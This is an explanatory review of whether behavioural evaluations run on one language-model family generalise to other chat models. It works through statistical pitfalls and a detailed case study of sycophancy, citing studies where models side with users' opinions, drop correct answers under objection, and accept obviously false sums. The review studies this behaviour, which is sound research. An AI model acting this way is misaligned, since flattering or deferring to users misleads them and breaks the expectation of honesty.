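# Do behavioural evaluations of one language model family across sizes generalise to other chat models?

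## What is being generalised, and why one family is a sample of one

A behavioural evaluation of a language model scores what the model tends to do, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong, rather than what it can do. Researchers often run one on several sizes of one developer's model, plot the score against size, and describe the result as a fact about language models. That description holds only if the result comes from size, which every developer can vary, and not from how one developer trained its models. Trends with size can differ between sets of models. For example, sycophancy, or siding with the user, rose with size in two sets but not in a third.

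This is a problem of external validity, the extent to which a finding holds beyond the models, prompts and conditions originally tested. Lin (2027) warns in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review for psychologists who experiment on language models, that findings in GPT-4 do not automatically carry over to LLaMA or Claude. Differences in architecture and training can produce systems that look alike but work differently.

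### From raw text to a chat model

Developers build a chat model in stages. The first and longest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but doesn't reliably answer questions, and may well respond to one with more questions. Post-training is everything the developer then does to turn the base model into an assistant.

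Post-training usually starts with instruction tuning, which is further training on example requests paired with good answers. Training on preferences tends to follow. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict those choices and score new answers, then adjusts the chat model so that its answers score higher, normally with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of judgments without the scoring model. It directly raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. The training recipe is the data, objectives, order and settings of all these stages.

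Training recipes differ more than the shared label "chat model" suggests. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) compared three openly available sets of models, each with different post-training. The Llama 2 chat models went through RLHF. The FLAN-T5 models were instruction-tuned on more than 1,800 language tasks, with no training on human preferences. The Pythia DPO models were existing base models that other researchers had trained with DPO on preference data from Anthropic. These differences matter for a behaviour like sycophancy, because RLHF can induce agreement when human raters reward it, as Lin notes. Sycophancy that arises this way has no obvious reason to appear in FLAN-T5.

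### Why researchers test one family

A model family is a set of models that share an architecture and a similar pretraining procedure but differ in parameter count (the number of adjustable values in the model). Bentham and colleagues use nearly the same definition. It doesn't specify post-training, which is a real gap when studying chat behaviour. *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024), a study of how test scores grow with size, treated the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model as separate families, which raised its count from 30 families to 53. This is the safer way to count when post-training may shape the behaviour being studied.

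A good reason to study one family is that its training recipe stays roughly constant across sizes, so a difference between a small and a large model is probably an effect of size. If the two models came from different developers, their recipes would differ too. Even within a family, a developer may train the larger models on more text, which is why the scaling law of Maia Polo and colleagues has separate terms for parameter count and amount of training data.

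The other reason is limited access to models. Bentham and colleagues wanted to retest an Anthropic result about whether a model's written reasoning influences its answer. The result came from a single family of models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. They could not use Anthropic's models because the public interface offered only one size, and they could not confirm that it was one of the models in the original study. Only Anthropic could have rerun the original experiment. Open models are not always a suitable substitute. Bentham and colleagues left out the popular open families Mistral and MPT because neither came in enough sizes to show a trend. Maia Polo and colleagues quote an earlier complaint that researchers often fit scaling results to only three to five models of one family.

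Studying one family is a sensible way to learn what size does under one training recipe, but the result may not hold for models trained with a different one.

### Other sizes, other recipes

A reader can generalise the result to other sizes or to other training recipes. Suppose a developer tests models between 1 billion and 100 billion parameters. A claim about the same developer's 30-billion-parameter model interpolates between tested sizes, and a claim about its trillion-parameter model assumes that the trend continues. Testing more sizes would help support both claims. A claim about another developer's models assumes that the trend would be the same with different data, raters and settings, and testing more of the original developer's sizes provides almost no evidence for that. Saying "larger models are more sycophantic" generalises in both ways at once, which is easy to miss.

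It also matters which feature of the result generalises. The level is how often a model shows the behaviour, say on 60% of prompts. The size trend is the direction and steepness of the change in level as parameter count grows within a family. The turning point is the size at which the trend changes direction, if it does. The prompt pattern is which prompts trigger the behaviour in a given model.

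The level, the size trend, the turning point and the prompt pattern can transfer separately. If two families' scores rise with size at the same rate but stay 20 points apart, the size trend transfers and the level does not. Bentham and colleagues tested the trend and the turning point separately, asking whether faithfulness starts to fall with size in other families and whether the fall begins near 13 billion parameters, as it had in Anthropic's models. The prompt pattern is the least tied to the others. If two models each side with the user on 60% of prompts, the two sets of prompts may be identical or may share only a third of their prompts. In the second case, a developer who patched one model's failures could miss most of the other's.

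Score levels can shift even when the model stays the same. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models on scenarios with two legitimate options and no answer key. The score is the share of responses on one side of a value scale. Changing the role, topic, language or sampling temperature (a setting for how random the output is) could move a score by more than 20% of the scale, although the ranking of the models remained stable. A figure like "60% sycophantic" therefore describes a model on a particular set of test items. It may not hold for the same model on other questions, so there is little reason to expect it to hold for a different model.

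### The fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists had the same problem with words. Herbert H. Clark (1973), in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*, criticised colleagues who tested many people on a handful of words and then drew conclusions about language. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, retell Clark's thought experiment, in which people handle nouns and verbs equally well. One experimenter tests participants on some nouns and verbs and finds a significant advantage for nouns. Another uses different words and finds a significant advantage for verbs. Both results may replicate perfectly with new participants, because each is true of the words on that experimenter's list, even though neither is true of nouns and verbs in general.

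In statistical terms, both experimenters treated a random effect as a fixed one. A fixed effect is constant across the population of interest, while a random effect varies between members. Researchers who test a few members and generalise to all of them assume, usually without saying so, that it makes no difference which members they chose.

A large sample of participants does not make up for a small sample of stimuli. Mitterer (2022), in *A “names-as-fixed-effect fallacy” in studies of name-based racial discrimination*, examined an experiment in which more than 250,000 people received emails from senders whose names suggested a Black or a white identity, but which used only 10 names. The experiment therefore provides a lot of evidence about how people respond to those ten names, but little about how much names vary. In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni argues that psychologists normally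 model the variation between participants but ignore the variation between stimuli, tasks or research sites, even though they plainly mean to generalise over those too. This can dramatically increase false positives.

Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count how often the word "mango" appears in a list of 20 words. Over 500 trials, each with a new list, it was correct 48.2% of the time. The textbook 95% margin of error is 1.96·√(q(1−q)/n), where q is the success rate and n the number of trials, which gives about 4.4 points here. Accuracy was 76.2% after a trivial rewording of the request, and 29.6% when "mango" and "peach" were replaced with "airedale" and "aspidistra". The margin was correct for new lists under the same wording. Ball and colleagues point out that it was only a lower bound for the claim "GPT-4 can count twenty items with this accuracy", and these differences show that the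 uncertainty in that claim was much larger.

The parallel is exact if model families replace the nouns. Current statistical advice does not usually cover this case because it is meant for a different question. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, sets out a careful method for ranking several models on the same test, treating questions as random effects and models as fixed effects. When he applied it to six models of around 7 billion parameters on 1,497 questions, only three of the fifteen pairwise differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Treating models as fixed effects is right for ranking those six, but the error bars then show only how the results might vary with new questions and give no information about a seventh model.

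### Pseudoreplication

Ecologists call a closely related mistake pseudoreplication. In *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, Hurlbert (1984) imagines a researcher who wants to know how fast maple leaves rot on a lake bed at a depth of one metre. The researcher fills eight net bags with leaves, sinks them all at the same spot, and weighs them a month later. The eight bags give a good average for that spot but don't show how the rate varies elsewhere at that depth. If the researcher does the same at ten metres and finds a significant difference, it is a difference between two spots, and two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much.

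Hurlbert calls it pseudoreplication when a researcher tests for an effect against the wrong source of variation, here using the scatter between neighbouring bags to test a claim about depths. In experiments without a manipulation, he writes, it often happens because the measurements cover a smaller space than the hypothesis does. He found it in 27% of the 176 field studies he checked, and in 48% of those that used inferential statistics. Lazic, Mellor and colleagues (2020) report in *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication* that more than half of published experiments in some fields still have it. In their example, researchers give a drug to pregnant rodents and then measure the pups. The genuine replicates are the mothers, however many pups each one has. Similarly, the genuine replicates in a size study are the training recipes, however many model sizes each one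 produces.

Evaluations of language models can contain false replicates at several levels. At the lowest level, a thousand completions from one model are analysed as if they were a thousand participants, which Lin lists among the standard threats to validity. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of models that become broadly harmful after narrow fine-tuning, treats each prompt, with its paraphrases and all the answers to it, as a single unit. For one of its measurements, counting every row of data separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

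Different prompts for the same model are the next level up. Didenko and colleagues cite a formula from survey statistics, the design effect, which is 1 + ρ(n − 1) for groups of n answers whose members correlate at ρ. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers. If answers from the same model had a ρ of 0.05, an invented value, then a thousand answers from one model would be equivalent to about 19.6 answers that each come from a different model, as evidence about the average level across models. Ten thousand answers would be equivalent to only 20.0.

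A single-family study is still useful. Hurlbert calls the procedure with the eight bags at one spot satisfactory as far as it goes. One family is enough to show that something can happen, and *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) observes that most current research tests claims of this form, "there is a model that allows for...". A safety researcher who wants to know whether sycophancy can grow with size needs only one family in which it does. The problem is that a result showing something can happen in one family is then reported in the abstract as what models generally do.

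### A slope for every family

The size of the missing uncertainty is easy to work out. Let y be the score of a model with N parameters from family f, in percentage points:

y = α + a_f + (β + b_f)·log10(N) + ε

Here α and β are the intercept and slope for the average family, a_f is the family's own offset in level, b_f is the difference between its slope and the average, and ε is the remaining noise in each score. Size enters as a base-ten logarithm, so the slope is in points per tenfold increase in parameters. The equation covers only the level and the size trend, because a straight line can't represent a turning point and averaging over prompts removes any pattern across them.

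Now suppose a researcher has measured slopes in F families and wants to predict the slope in a new one. The best guess is the average of the fitted slopes. Three things separate that guess from the truth:

- The new family has its own departure from the average, with variance τ², where τ is the spread (standard deviation) of slopes between families.
- The tested families had departures too, and these do not cancel out completely. Averaging leaves a variance of τ²/F.
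- Each fitted slope carries an error from the noise in its scores, with variance v. Averaging leaves v/F.

If the families are independent, their variances add, so the error variance of the prediction is τ² + (τ² + v)/F. Testing more sizes reduces v but does not change τ.

In an invented example, a developer tests six model sizes from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The noise in each score has a standard deviation of 2 points. The fitted slope is +8 points per tenfold increase in parameters, and the spread of slopes between families is 10 points per tenfold increase.

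Within the family, v is the noise variance divided by the sum of squared distances of the sizes from their midpoint. On the log scale the six sizes are at 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, so the sum is 2.8. With a noise variance of 4, v is 4/2.8, or about 1.43, and the slope's standard error is about 1.2 points. A slope of +8 is almost seven standard errors from zero, which is strong evidence that the behaviour rises with size in this family.

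For a new family, the error variance is 100 + 101.43, so the prediction error is about 14 points. If the errors are normally distributed and nothing else is known about the average slope, there is about a 29% chance that the new family's slope is negative and its models show the opposite trend.

If the developer tests twelve sizes over the same range instead of six, the standard error within the family falls from 1.2 to 0.9, but the prediction error for a new family only falls from 14.19 to 14.17. Testing six families with an average slope of +8 reduces the prediction error to about 11, with a 23% chance that a seventh family has a negative slope. No number of families can reduce this error below 10, because the new family's slope can still differ from the average. Testing six families instead of one also reduces the standard error of the average slope from about 10 points to about 4. It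 is therefore much easier to support the claim that chat models become more sycophantic with size on average than the claim that the next chat model will.

All of this depends on τ, as the same invented numbers show when only the spread changes.

| Spread of slopes between families (τ) | Prediction error from one family | Chance of a negative slope in a new family | Prediction error from six families | Chance of a negative slope in a new family |
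|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1 | 0.5% | 2.2 | below 0.1% |
| 5 | 7.2 | 13% | 5.4 | 7% |
| 10 | 14.2 | 29% | 10.8 | 23% |
| 20 | 28.3 | 39% | 21.6 | 36% |

A researcher with one family cannot tell which row applies. The data determine only the sum β + b_f, so a typical family with a slope of +8 and an unusual family in a world where the average slope is −5 produce the same six points. The usual variance formula divides by F − 1, which is zero here. Three families allow an estimate, but the 95% interval for the spread runs from about half the observed value to more than six times it. An estimate of zero is also not proof that the groups are all alike. In one of his simulations, Mandujano Reyes found that a standard program could estimate the variance between groups as exactly zero when the grouping in the data was weak but real.

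### How much slopes differ in practice

Published scores give some idea of a realistic τ, at least for abilities. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) tested factual and regional knowledge in 91 languages. The open model Apertus scored 38.0% with 8 billion parameters and 38.5% with 70 billion, while Llama 3.1 went from 34.7% to 54.5% between the same two sizes. Anyone who tested only one of these families would have concluded that size either hardly matters for this kind of knowledge or matters enormously, depending on the family. Three other families, Qwen 3, Aya Expanse and Gemma 3, gained roughly 7, 14 and 18 points per tenfold increase in size, against 0.5 for Apertus and 21 for Llama. The standard deviation of these five slopes is about 8 points, not far from the invented 10, but some of that must be noise because each family has only two or three sizes. All five slopes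 are positive, so the direction of the trend generalised across these families, but its steepness did not.

A tendency can run in different directions in different models. Averaging across them is then misleading, because an average near zero can mean either no effect or strong effects that cancel. *DEPART* (2026), an analysis of seven models in 54 languages, found this with a different variable, the number of pieces a model's software splits each word into. The effect of that number on performance was positive in some models and negative in others. A single pooled slope averaged the opposing effects towards zero, so the analysis used a separate slope for each model.

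Performance levels also vary between families, by amounts that depend on the task. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a study of school mathematics problems across languages, estimated the standard deviation between families as practically zero at one stage of the task, 0.54 log-odds at another and 1.33 at a third. At the third stage, if the average family succeeds half the time, a family one standard deviation above it succeeds 79% of the time.

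There is still a case for assuming τ = 0. Maia Polo and colleagues agree that a single scaling law typically fails across families, but they give each family only its own intercept and make all families share the slopes. A separate slope for every family would add too many unknowns to estimate from the few sizes available. With a common slope, one model from a new family is enough to estimate the family's intercept and predict the scores of its larger models. This approach predicted scores on twelve ability benchmarks well. But no common slope on size alone can fit Apertus and Llama 3.1, which were within four points of each other at 8 billion parameters and 16 points apart at 70 billion. The assumption looks riskier for tendencies, because post-training may push different families in opposite directions.

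The remedy is to add families, but they have to be numerous and reasonably independent. Didenko and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the usual corrections need about 50 groups to work; with panels of 11 to 20 models, tests with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% have an actual rate of 8% to 12%. Independence is harder to achieve. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* warns that language models are not mutually independent systems. For example, Bentham and colleagues checked a finding from Anthropic's models on the Pythia DPO models, which were trained on preference data from Anthropic.

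## Sycophancy: a rise with size that appeared in two families and not in a third

In 2022 Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published a test of whether a language model agrees with an opinion its user has just expressed. Agreement rose steeply with size in Anthropic's models, up to the largest at 52 billion parameters. The amount of RLHF made little difference, and the rise appeared even in models with none. Other researchers then used the same questions to test Google's PaLM models, which showed the same rise, and OpenAI's base models, which did not. Newer studies use different tests on newer chat models, and several find that larger models give in to the user less.

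### What the 2022 test measures

Each prompt opens with a short invented biography that reveals the user's view on an issue, then asks for the model's view. A prompt in this style might read: "Hello, I'm Marta, a retired bus driver from Leeds. I think cities should ban private cars from their centres. Do you agree or disagree that cities should ban private cars from their centres? (A) Agree (B) Disagree." This is followed by a marker that opens the assistant's turn and the words "I believe the best answer is", which the model completes with a letter. The sycophantic answer here is (A), but it would be (B) if Marta opposed the ban.

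The score is the share of questions on which the model picks the user's side. With two options, a model that ignores the biography should score about 50%. The questions have no correct answer, so the score is not an error rate.

The result for models without RLHF was the surprising one, because to score far above 50%, a base model has to predict that the assistant will share the user's opinion without any information about that assistant. Perez and colleagues thought this was perhaps to be expected, because people on sites like Reddit often talk to others with similar views. If that is the reason, other base models trained on internet text should show the same rise.

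### OpenAI's base models stayed near 50%

In August 2023 an independent researcher ran the test on OpenAI's models, using its questions about research on language processing. Anthropic's models had shown the same basic trends on these questions as on the political ones used in its best-known plot. OpenAI's base model davinci sided with the user 53.7% of the time and the newer davinci-002 53.5%, each with a margin of error between 2 and 3 points. Agreement did not increase with size. An OpenAI employee then ran the test on the unreleased base version of GPT-4, which sided with the user on 56.7% of 1,000 questions. With a margin of about 3 points, this slight lean towards the user is probably real, but it is very small for such a capable model.

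OpenAI's post-trained models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 often took the user's side, but text-davinci-001 did so much less. Sycophancy in OpenAI's models therefore seemed to depend on post-training, whereas in Anthropic's it depended on size and hardly at all on RLHF.

The researcher and several readers, including one of the Anthropic authors, tried to explain the difference. The Anthropic author suspected that it came from the scoring. The retest averaged the probability that a model gave to the user's answer, while Anthropic had counted the questions on which the user's answer was the more likely one. A model that gives the user's answer a probability of 55% on every question scores 55% under the retest's rule and 100% under Anthropic's, so a slight lean could look like extreme sycophancy. But when the researcher rescored the models with Anthropic's rule, the results were very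 similar.

Another reader noticed that the retest had left out the words "I believe the best answer is". Adding them changed the results slightly, raising davinci from 53.7% to 56.7% and lowering davinci-002 from 53.5% to 52.6%.

It was also possible that Anthropic's "zero steps of RLHF" models were not true base models. Anthropic's earlier training method included a stage that made a model behave as if it had just read fourteen conversations with a polite, helpful assistant, which could easily make it more agreeable. However, the 2022 paper describes the zero-step models as pretrained language models. The reader who suggested this explanation found the result odd after hearing that one of the authors had already answered the question.

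None of these checks explained the difference. One remaining suggestion was that how often a base model agrees depends on which websites it was trained on, since people agree a lot on some and argue on others. Nobody in the discussion could test this because neither company had published its pretraining data.

### PaLM showed the rise, and instruction tuning added to it

In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters on Anthropic's questions about politics, philosophy and language-processing research. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8% from the smallest model to the middle one and by another 10.0% from the middle one to the largest. If these are percentage points, agreement rose by about 22 points per tenfold increase in parameters over the first interval and about 11 over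 the second. When the prompt left out the user's opinion, the models did not favour the answers that would have matched it, so the opinion must have caused the rise.

This is a strong replication because it used another developer's models, different training data and a model ten times the size of Anthropic's largest. But Wei and colleagues saw no clear reason why larger models should be more sycophantic, and they suggest in a footnote that larger models may be better at spotting which option matches the user's view. A small model that scores 50% may be independent, or it may have failed to connect the biography with the options. If it failed to connect them, the rise with size shows better reading, and the willingness to agree could be the same at every size. One control would be to ask each model which option the user would choose. Poor reading is unlikely to explain OpenAI's result, though,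 because GPT-4's base model could surely identify the user's view and still agreed only 56.7% of the time.

Instruction tuning raised agreement by 26.0% in the 8-billion-parameter PaLM model, more than scaling up to 62 billion parameters did but slightly less than scaling up to 540 billion did. The tuned models, called Flan-PaLM, went through the same kind of instruction tuning as FLAN-T5, which uses no human preference judgments, so sycophancy can arise without RLHF. Wei and colleagues suggest that the tuning data may not teach a model to distinguish a user's opinions from their instructions.

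They also tried 2,500 obviously false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the user gave no opinion, all the Flan-PaLM models except the smallest rejected nearly every sum. When the user claimed to believe the sum, models of all sizes tended to agree, including those that could tell it was false.

A short extra round of training reversed part of this. Wei and colleagues trained the Flan-PaLM models for 1,000 steps on invented prompts in which a claim's truth had nothing to do with the user's opinion. Agreement on the opinion questions fell by between 4.7% and 10.0%. The largest drop was as big as the rise in sycophancy between the base models with 62 and 540 billion parameters. The larger models also almost stopped accepting false sums, but the 8-billion-parameter model began to accept all of them.

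According to another footnote, ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, showed no significant sycophancy in preliminary tests, possibly because of extra fine-tuning data or hidden text in their prompts. Predictions based on the PaLM trend would therefore have been wrong for these leading chatbots of 2023.

### Deferring to a claim and abandoning an answer

Much of the disagreement about base models may come from using "sycophancy" for two behaviours. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) measured 13 saved versions of models from five open model lines, taken at different stages of training. Every base model deferred to a claim in the prompt. The tendency to drop an earlier answer because the user objected was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained one.

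The 2022 test is closer to a test of deference, because the user gives a view before the model has given an answer. OpenAI's base models, at 54% to 57%, may have had a weak form of the same tendency. The two results would then agree that base models are sycophantic, but still differ on how strongly and on whether the tendency grows with size.

Other studies support the idea that post-training strengthens sycophancy that is already there. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which a suggested answer began to influence OLMo 2, an open model, within the first few billion words or word fragments of pretraining. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined Llama-3.1-8B's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. The ten early heads with the strongest effect on agreement in the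 instruction-tuned model had an effect of 0.116 in that model and 0.051 in the base model.

That comparison required a change to the prompts. "I believe the answer is B" relies on the convention that "I" means the user and "you" means the model, which a model learns in post-training. A base model may read the sentence differently, so its score on a test written for chat models is hard to interpret.

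Post-training makes models give in sooner in some cases but not in others. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) counted how many of five turns a model lasted before adopting a user's unethical view. The base version of Qwen-2.5-72B lasted an average of 1.77 turns, and the instruction-tuned version lasted 1.32. Most of the other families showed the same pattern, but Gemma did not. Base and instruction-tuned models did not clearly differ on questions with a false assumption built in.

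### Larger chat models resist wrong answers better

The clearest recent evidence of a fall with size comes from factual questions. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) tested 14 instruction-tuned models, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral's Ministral, on about 42,600 questions with short, checkable answers. They asked each question on its own, then with a correct suggestion from the user, then with an incorrect one, phrasing the suggestions in 21 ways. Their sycophancy rate is the share of a model's correct answers that become wrong after an incorrect suggestion. The average rate was close to 20%.

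All 14 models gave in sometimes, but larger models did so less often. Most of the improvement came between 1 and 10 billion parameters, after which the trend levelled off. Only six models are in that range, and five of them are Llama or Ministral, so the steepest part of the trend depends mainly on those two families. Qwen models were the most easily swayed overall.

Larger models are also more accurate, which makes this result hard to compare with the one from 2022. Across the 14 models, accuracy and the sycophancy rate correlated at −0.73. In most families, larger models were also more likely to accept a correct suggestion when their own answer had been wrong. Seo and colleagues may therefore have measured a better ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones. That ability doesn't help on Anthropic's opinion questions, because neither side is wrong.

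The fall extends beyond factual questions. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* also reports that larger models changed their position later and less often in tests that included debates, which have no answer key. But in a debate the model has to defend a position over several turns, while in the 2022 test it only has to choose one.

### Models of the same size can differ widely

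Size alone is a poor guide to how a particular chat model will behave. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) found that resistance to false premises grew with size among five Qwen models, but two 4-billion-parameter models from different generations scored 13.09 and 6.42 on their internal measure of this resistance. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) tested how much nine open models changed their answers when the user sounded more confident, more upset or more in need of reassurance. The one 70-billion-parameter model was the steadiest, but models between 7 and 14 billion parameters varied widely. This test measures sensitivity to wording rather than how sycophantic a model is overall, and some models agreed with the user almost regardless of wording.

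Two studies of vision-language models, which take both images and text, appear to contradict each other. *SycoPhantasy* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) reports that sycophancy fell with size, from 22.3% in a model with 450 million parameters to 6.0% in one with 7 billion, a correlation of −0.96. But the six models came from six different teams, so the effect of size can't be separated from the effect of the training recipe. Without the smallest model, the correlation weakens to about −0.71, which is not statistically significant with only five models. Sycophancy also differed between the two 7-billion-parameter models, at 10.5% and 6.0%.

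Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Psychoanalytic Perspective on VLM Behaviour*, found that total sycophancy rose with size in most of the models they tested. The total combines a strong indicator, in which a model changes its response after an instruction not to be sycophantic, and a weak one, in which a model picks a wrong option while admitting that the question contains a mistake. The strong indicator did not rise steadily with size. Shah and colleagues measured whether a model gave a high score for how well an image matched a description without citing enough visual evidence, and no user expressed an opinion in their test. These studies report opposite trends for "sycophancy", but they measure different behaviours.

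### A small change in wording can reverse the trend

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, provide a much better comparison because they gave the same models two versions of one test. In both, a model answers a multiple-choice question, the user objects, and the model answers again. In eleven of the objections the user only disputes the answer, for example with "Are you sure?", and in the other six the user also names a particular wrong option. The study used 1,000 questions that all 49 models had answered correctly at first, so a small model could not give in more often just because it had started with fewer right answers.

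| Model | Gives in when the user only objects | Gives in when the user names a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.6% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.7% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 5.3% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13.6% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.2% | 97.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.3% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.9% | 75.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.4% | 97.7% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 27.1% | 53.2% |

When the user objects without suggesting another answer, larger Qwen3 and Llama 3 models give in more, but the larger OLMo 2 model gives in less. When the user suggests a wrong answer, larger models give in less in all three families, though only slightly less in Qwen3. Someone who tested only Llama 3 could therefore find that sycophancy rises or falls with size, depending on whether the user suggested an answer.

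Blank and colleagues write that larger and more capable models are often more sycophantic, and they cite the 2022 and PaLM results in support. Their figures support this claim for two of the three families, and only when the objection doesn't name an answer.

Wording made a large difference for the smallest Qwen3 model, which almost never gave in to a bare objection but adopted a named wrong answer 59.1% of the time. This is probably because repeating a letter from the prompt is easy, while abandoning an answer without a suggested replacement requires the model to understand the objection and choose something else. Confidence in its original answers is an unlikely explanation. Wei and colleagues make a similar point in a footnote about larger models being better at spotting the user's option. Sycophancy may therefore rise with size partly because larger models are more capable of it.

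These figures also give a rough idea of τ, the spread of slopes between families, for a tendency rather than an ability. For bare objections, the fitted slopes are about +6 points per tenfold increase in parameters for Qwen3, +23 for Llama 3 and −29 for OLMo 2. Their standard deviation is about 26, compared with about 8 for the five families tested on regional knowledge. Three slopes are too few to estimate τ precisely, and the OLMo 2 slope comes from only two models, so some of the spread is noise. Even so, the average slope of almost exactly zero does not describe any of the three families.

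### Ordinary preference data can raise or lower sycophancy

Blank and colleagues also traced where one model's sycophancy came from. OLMo-3-7B gave in to bare objections 12.5% of the time after instruction tuning and 31.6% after DPO. The final training stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, left the rate almost unchanged at 33.0%.

The DPO data did not obviously favour sycophancy. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and just 11 examples in total involved a user correcting a fact. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a user's false belief, it was the preferred answer only 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible for the sycophancy did not reduce it.

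The cause was mostly which models wrote the answers. In half of the main dataset, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model is better in many ways, but it is also more than twenty times as likely to give in to a bare objection. DPO passed on that difference along with the others.

Blank and colleagues tested this with 15 pairs of models from the same families. To predict how sycophantic the trained model would be, they divided the preferred writer's rate of giving in by the rejected writer's rate and took the natural logarithm. This measure explained 76% of the variation. For the original Qwen pair it is ln(13.6/0.6), or about 3.1, and training on that pair's answers alone gave a sycophancy rate of 38.1%. For Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B it is about 0.9, and the rate was 15.8%. Swapping the original pair, so that the small model's answers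 were preferred, reduced the rate to 0.6%. But the swap also reduced accuracy on the full question set from 57.7% to 39.3%, partly because the model often failed to give a readable answer in the space allowed, so it is not a practical way to reduce sycophancy.

This makes it harder to count model families as independent evidence. The rise in sycophancy with size in Qwen3 helped set the level of sycophancy in OLMo 3, a model from another developer. If both behaved similarly, some of the agreement would come from the shared answers.

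DPO does not always have this effect. Tülu 3, an open recipe applied to Llama-3.1-8B, also includes a DPO stage, but its preferred and rejected answers came from a varied pool of models. The model's rate fell from 11.4% to 7.0% during DPO. Blank and colleagues then trained the instruction-tuned Tülu model on OLMo 3's preference data instead, and the rate rose to 28.6%, close to OLMo 3's 31.6%. For bare objections, two models with different pretraining reached nearly the same rate after the same preference training.

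The two models' rates no longer match when the user names a wrong answer. After training on the same preference data, Tülu gave in 60.8% of the time and OLMo 3 96.7%, not far from their rates of 71.4% and 97.5% before that training. The preference data largely determined how the models responded to a bare objection, but not how readily they adopted a suggested answer. This fits the finding in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that these behaviours have different origins.

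Human judgments seem to be a weaker cause of sycophancy than people often assume. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets in which people had compared answers. They calculated the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's public dataset, 8.6 in votes from the comparison site Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement concerned claims that deserved it. For false claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters favoured disagreement by 2.3. Knowing that a model was trained with RLHF therefore tells us little about how strongly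 its training favoured agreement.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on these datasets, so they can't say how much sycophancy each would produce. They did train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using an automated judge to score its answers. Instructions that emphasised values like supportiveness produced unwarranted agreement in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for instructions that played them down. So small choices in post-training can change the level of sycophancy without any change in model size. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a well-known example from a deployed product.

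The same researchers tested 14 chat models from several developers and found that the level of unwarranted agreement varied from 0.18% to 47.88%. Adding a short profile of the user just before the question raised it in all 14 models, but the size of the increase ranged from 0.3 to 21.4 percentage points.

### Family, period or measure

The newer studies measured sycophancy differently from the 2022 one, and they tested different families that developers trained in a different period. Any of these differences could explain why the trend reversed.

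The measure alone can clearly change the slope. Blank and colleagues kept the models and questions the same, and naming a wrong answer lowered the slope in every family, by about 11 points per tenfold increase in size for Qwen3, 47 for Llama 3 and 38 for OLMo 2. Part of this is a ceiling effect, since the rate can hardly rise with size when small models already give in 97% of the time. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, also found evidence inside a model that sycophancy has more than one form. The outputs of the three proposed forms they studied were so similar that a classifier reading only the text identified the form 57.8% of the time, but the model's internal activity separated them perfectly from the fourteenth layer onwards.

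Differences in how sycophancy was measured cannot explain all the variation, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's base models differed on the same questions, even after the retest adopted Anthropic's scoring and prompt ending. OLMo 2 and Llama 3 also differed on the same bare objections. Some of the variation must come from differences between the families, including everything their developers did differently.

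The contrast between opinions and facts doesn't explain the results well either. Flan-PaLM models of every size accepted incorrect sums that most of them could identify as incorrect, so larger models are not always more resistant on factual questions. Larger models also kept their positions longer in debates about questions with no factual answer.

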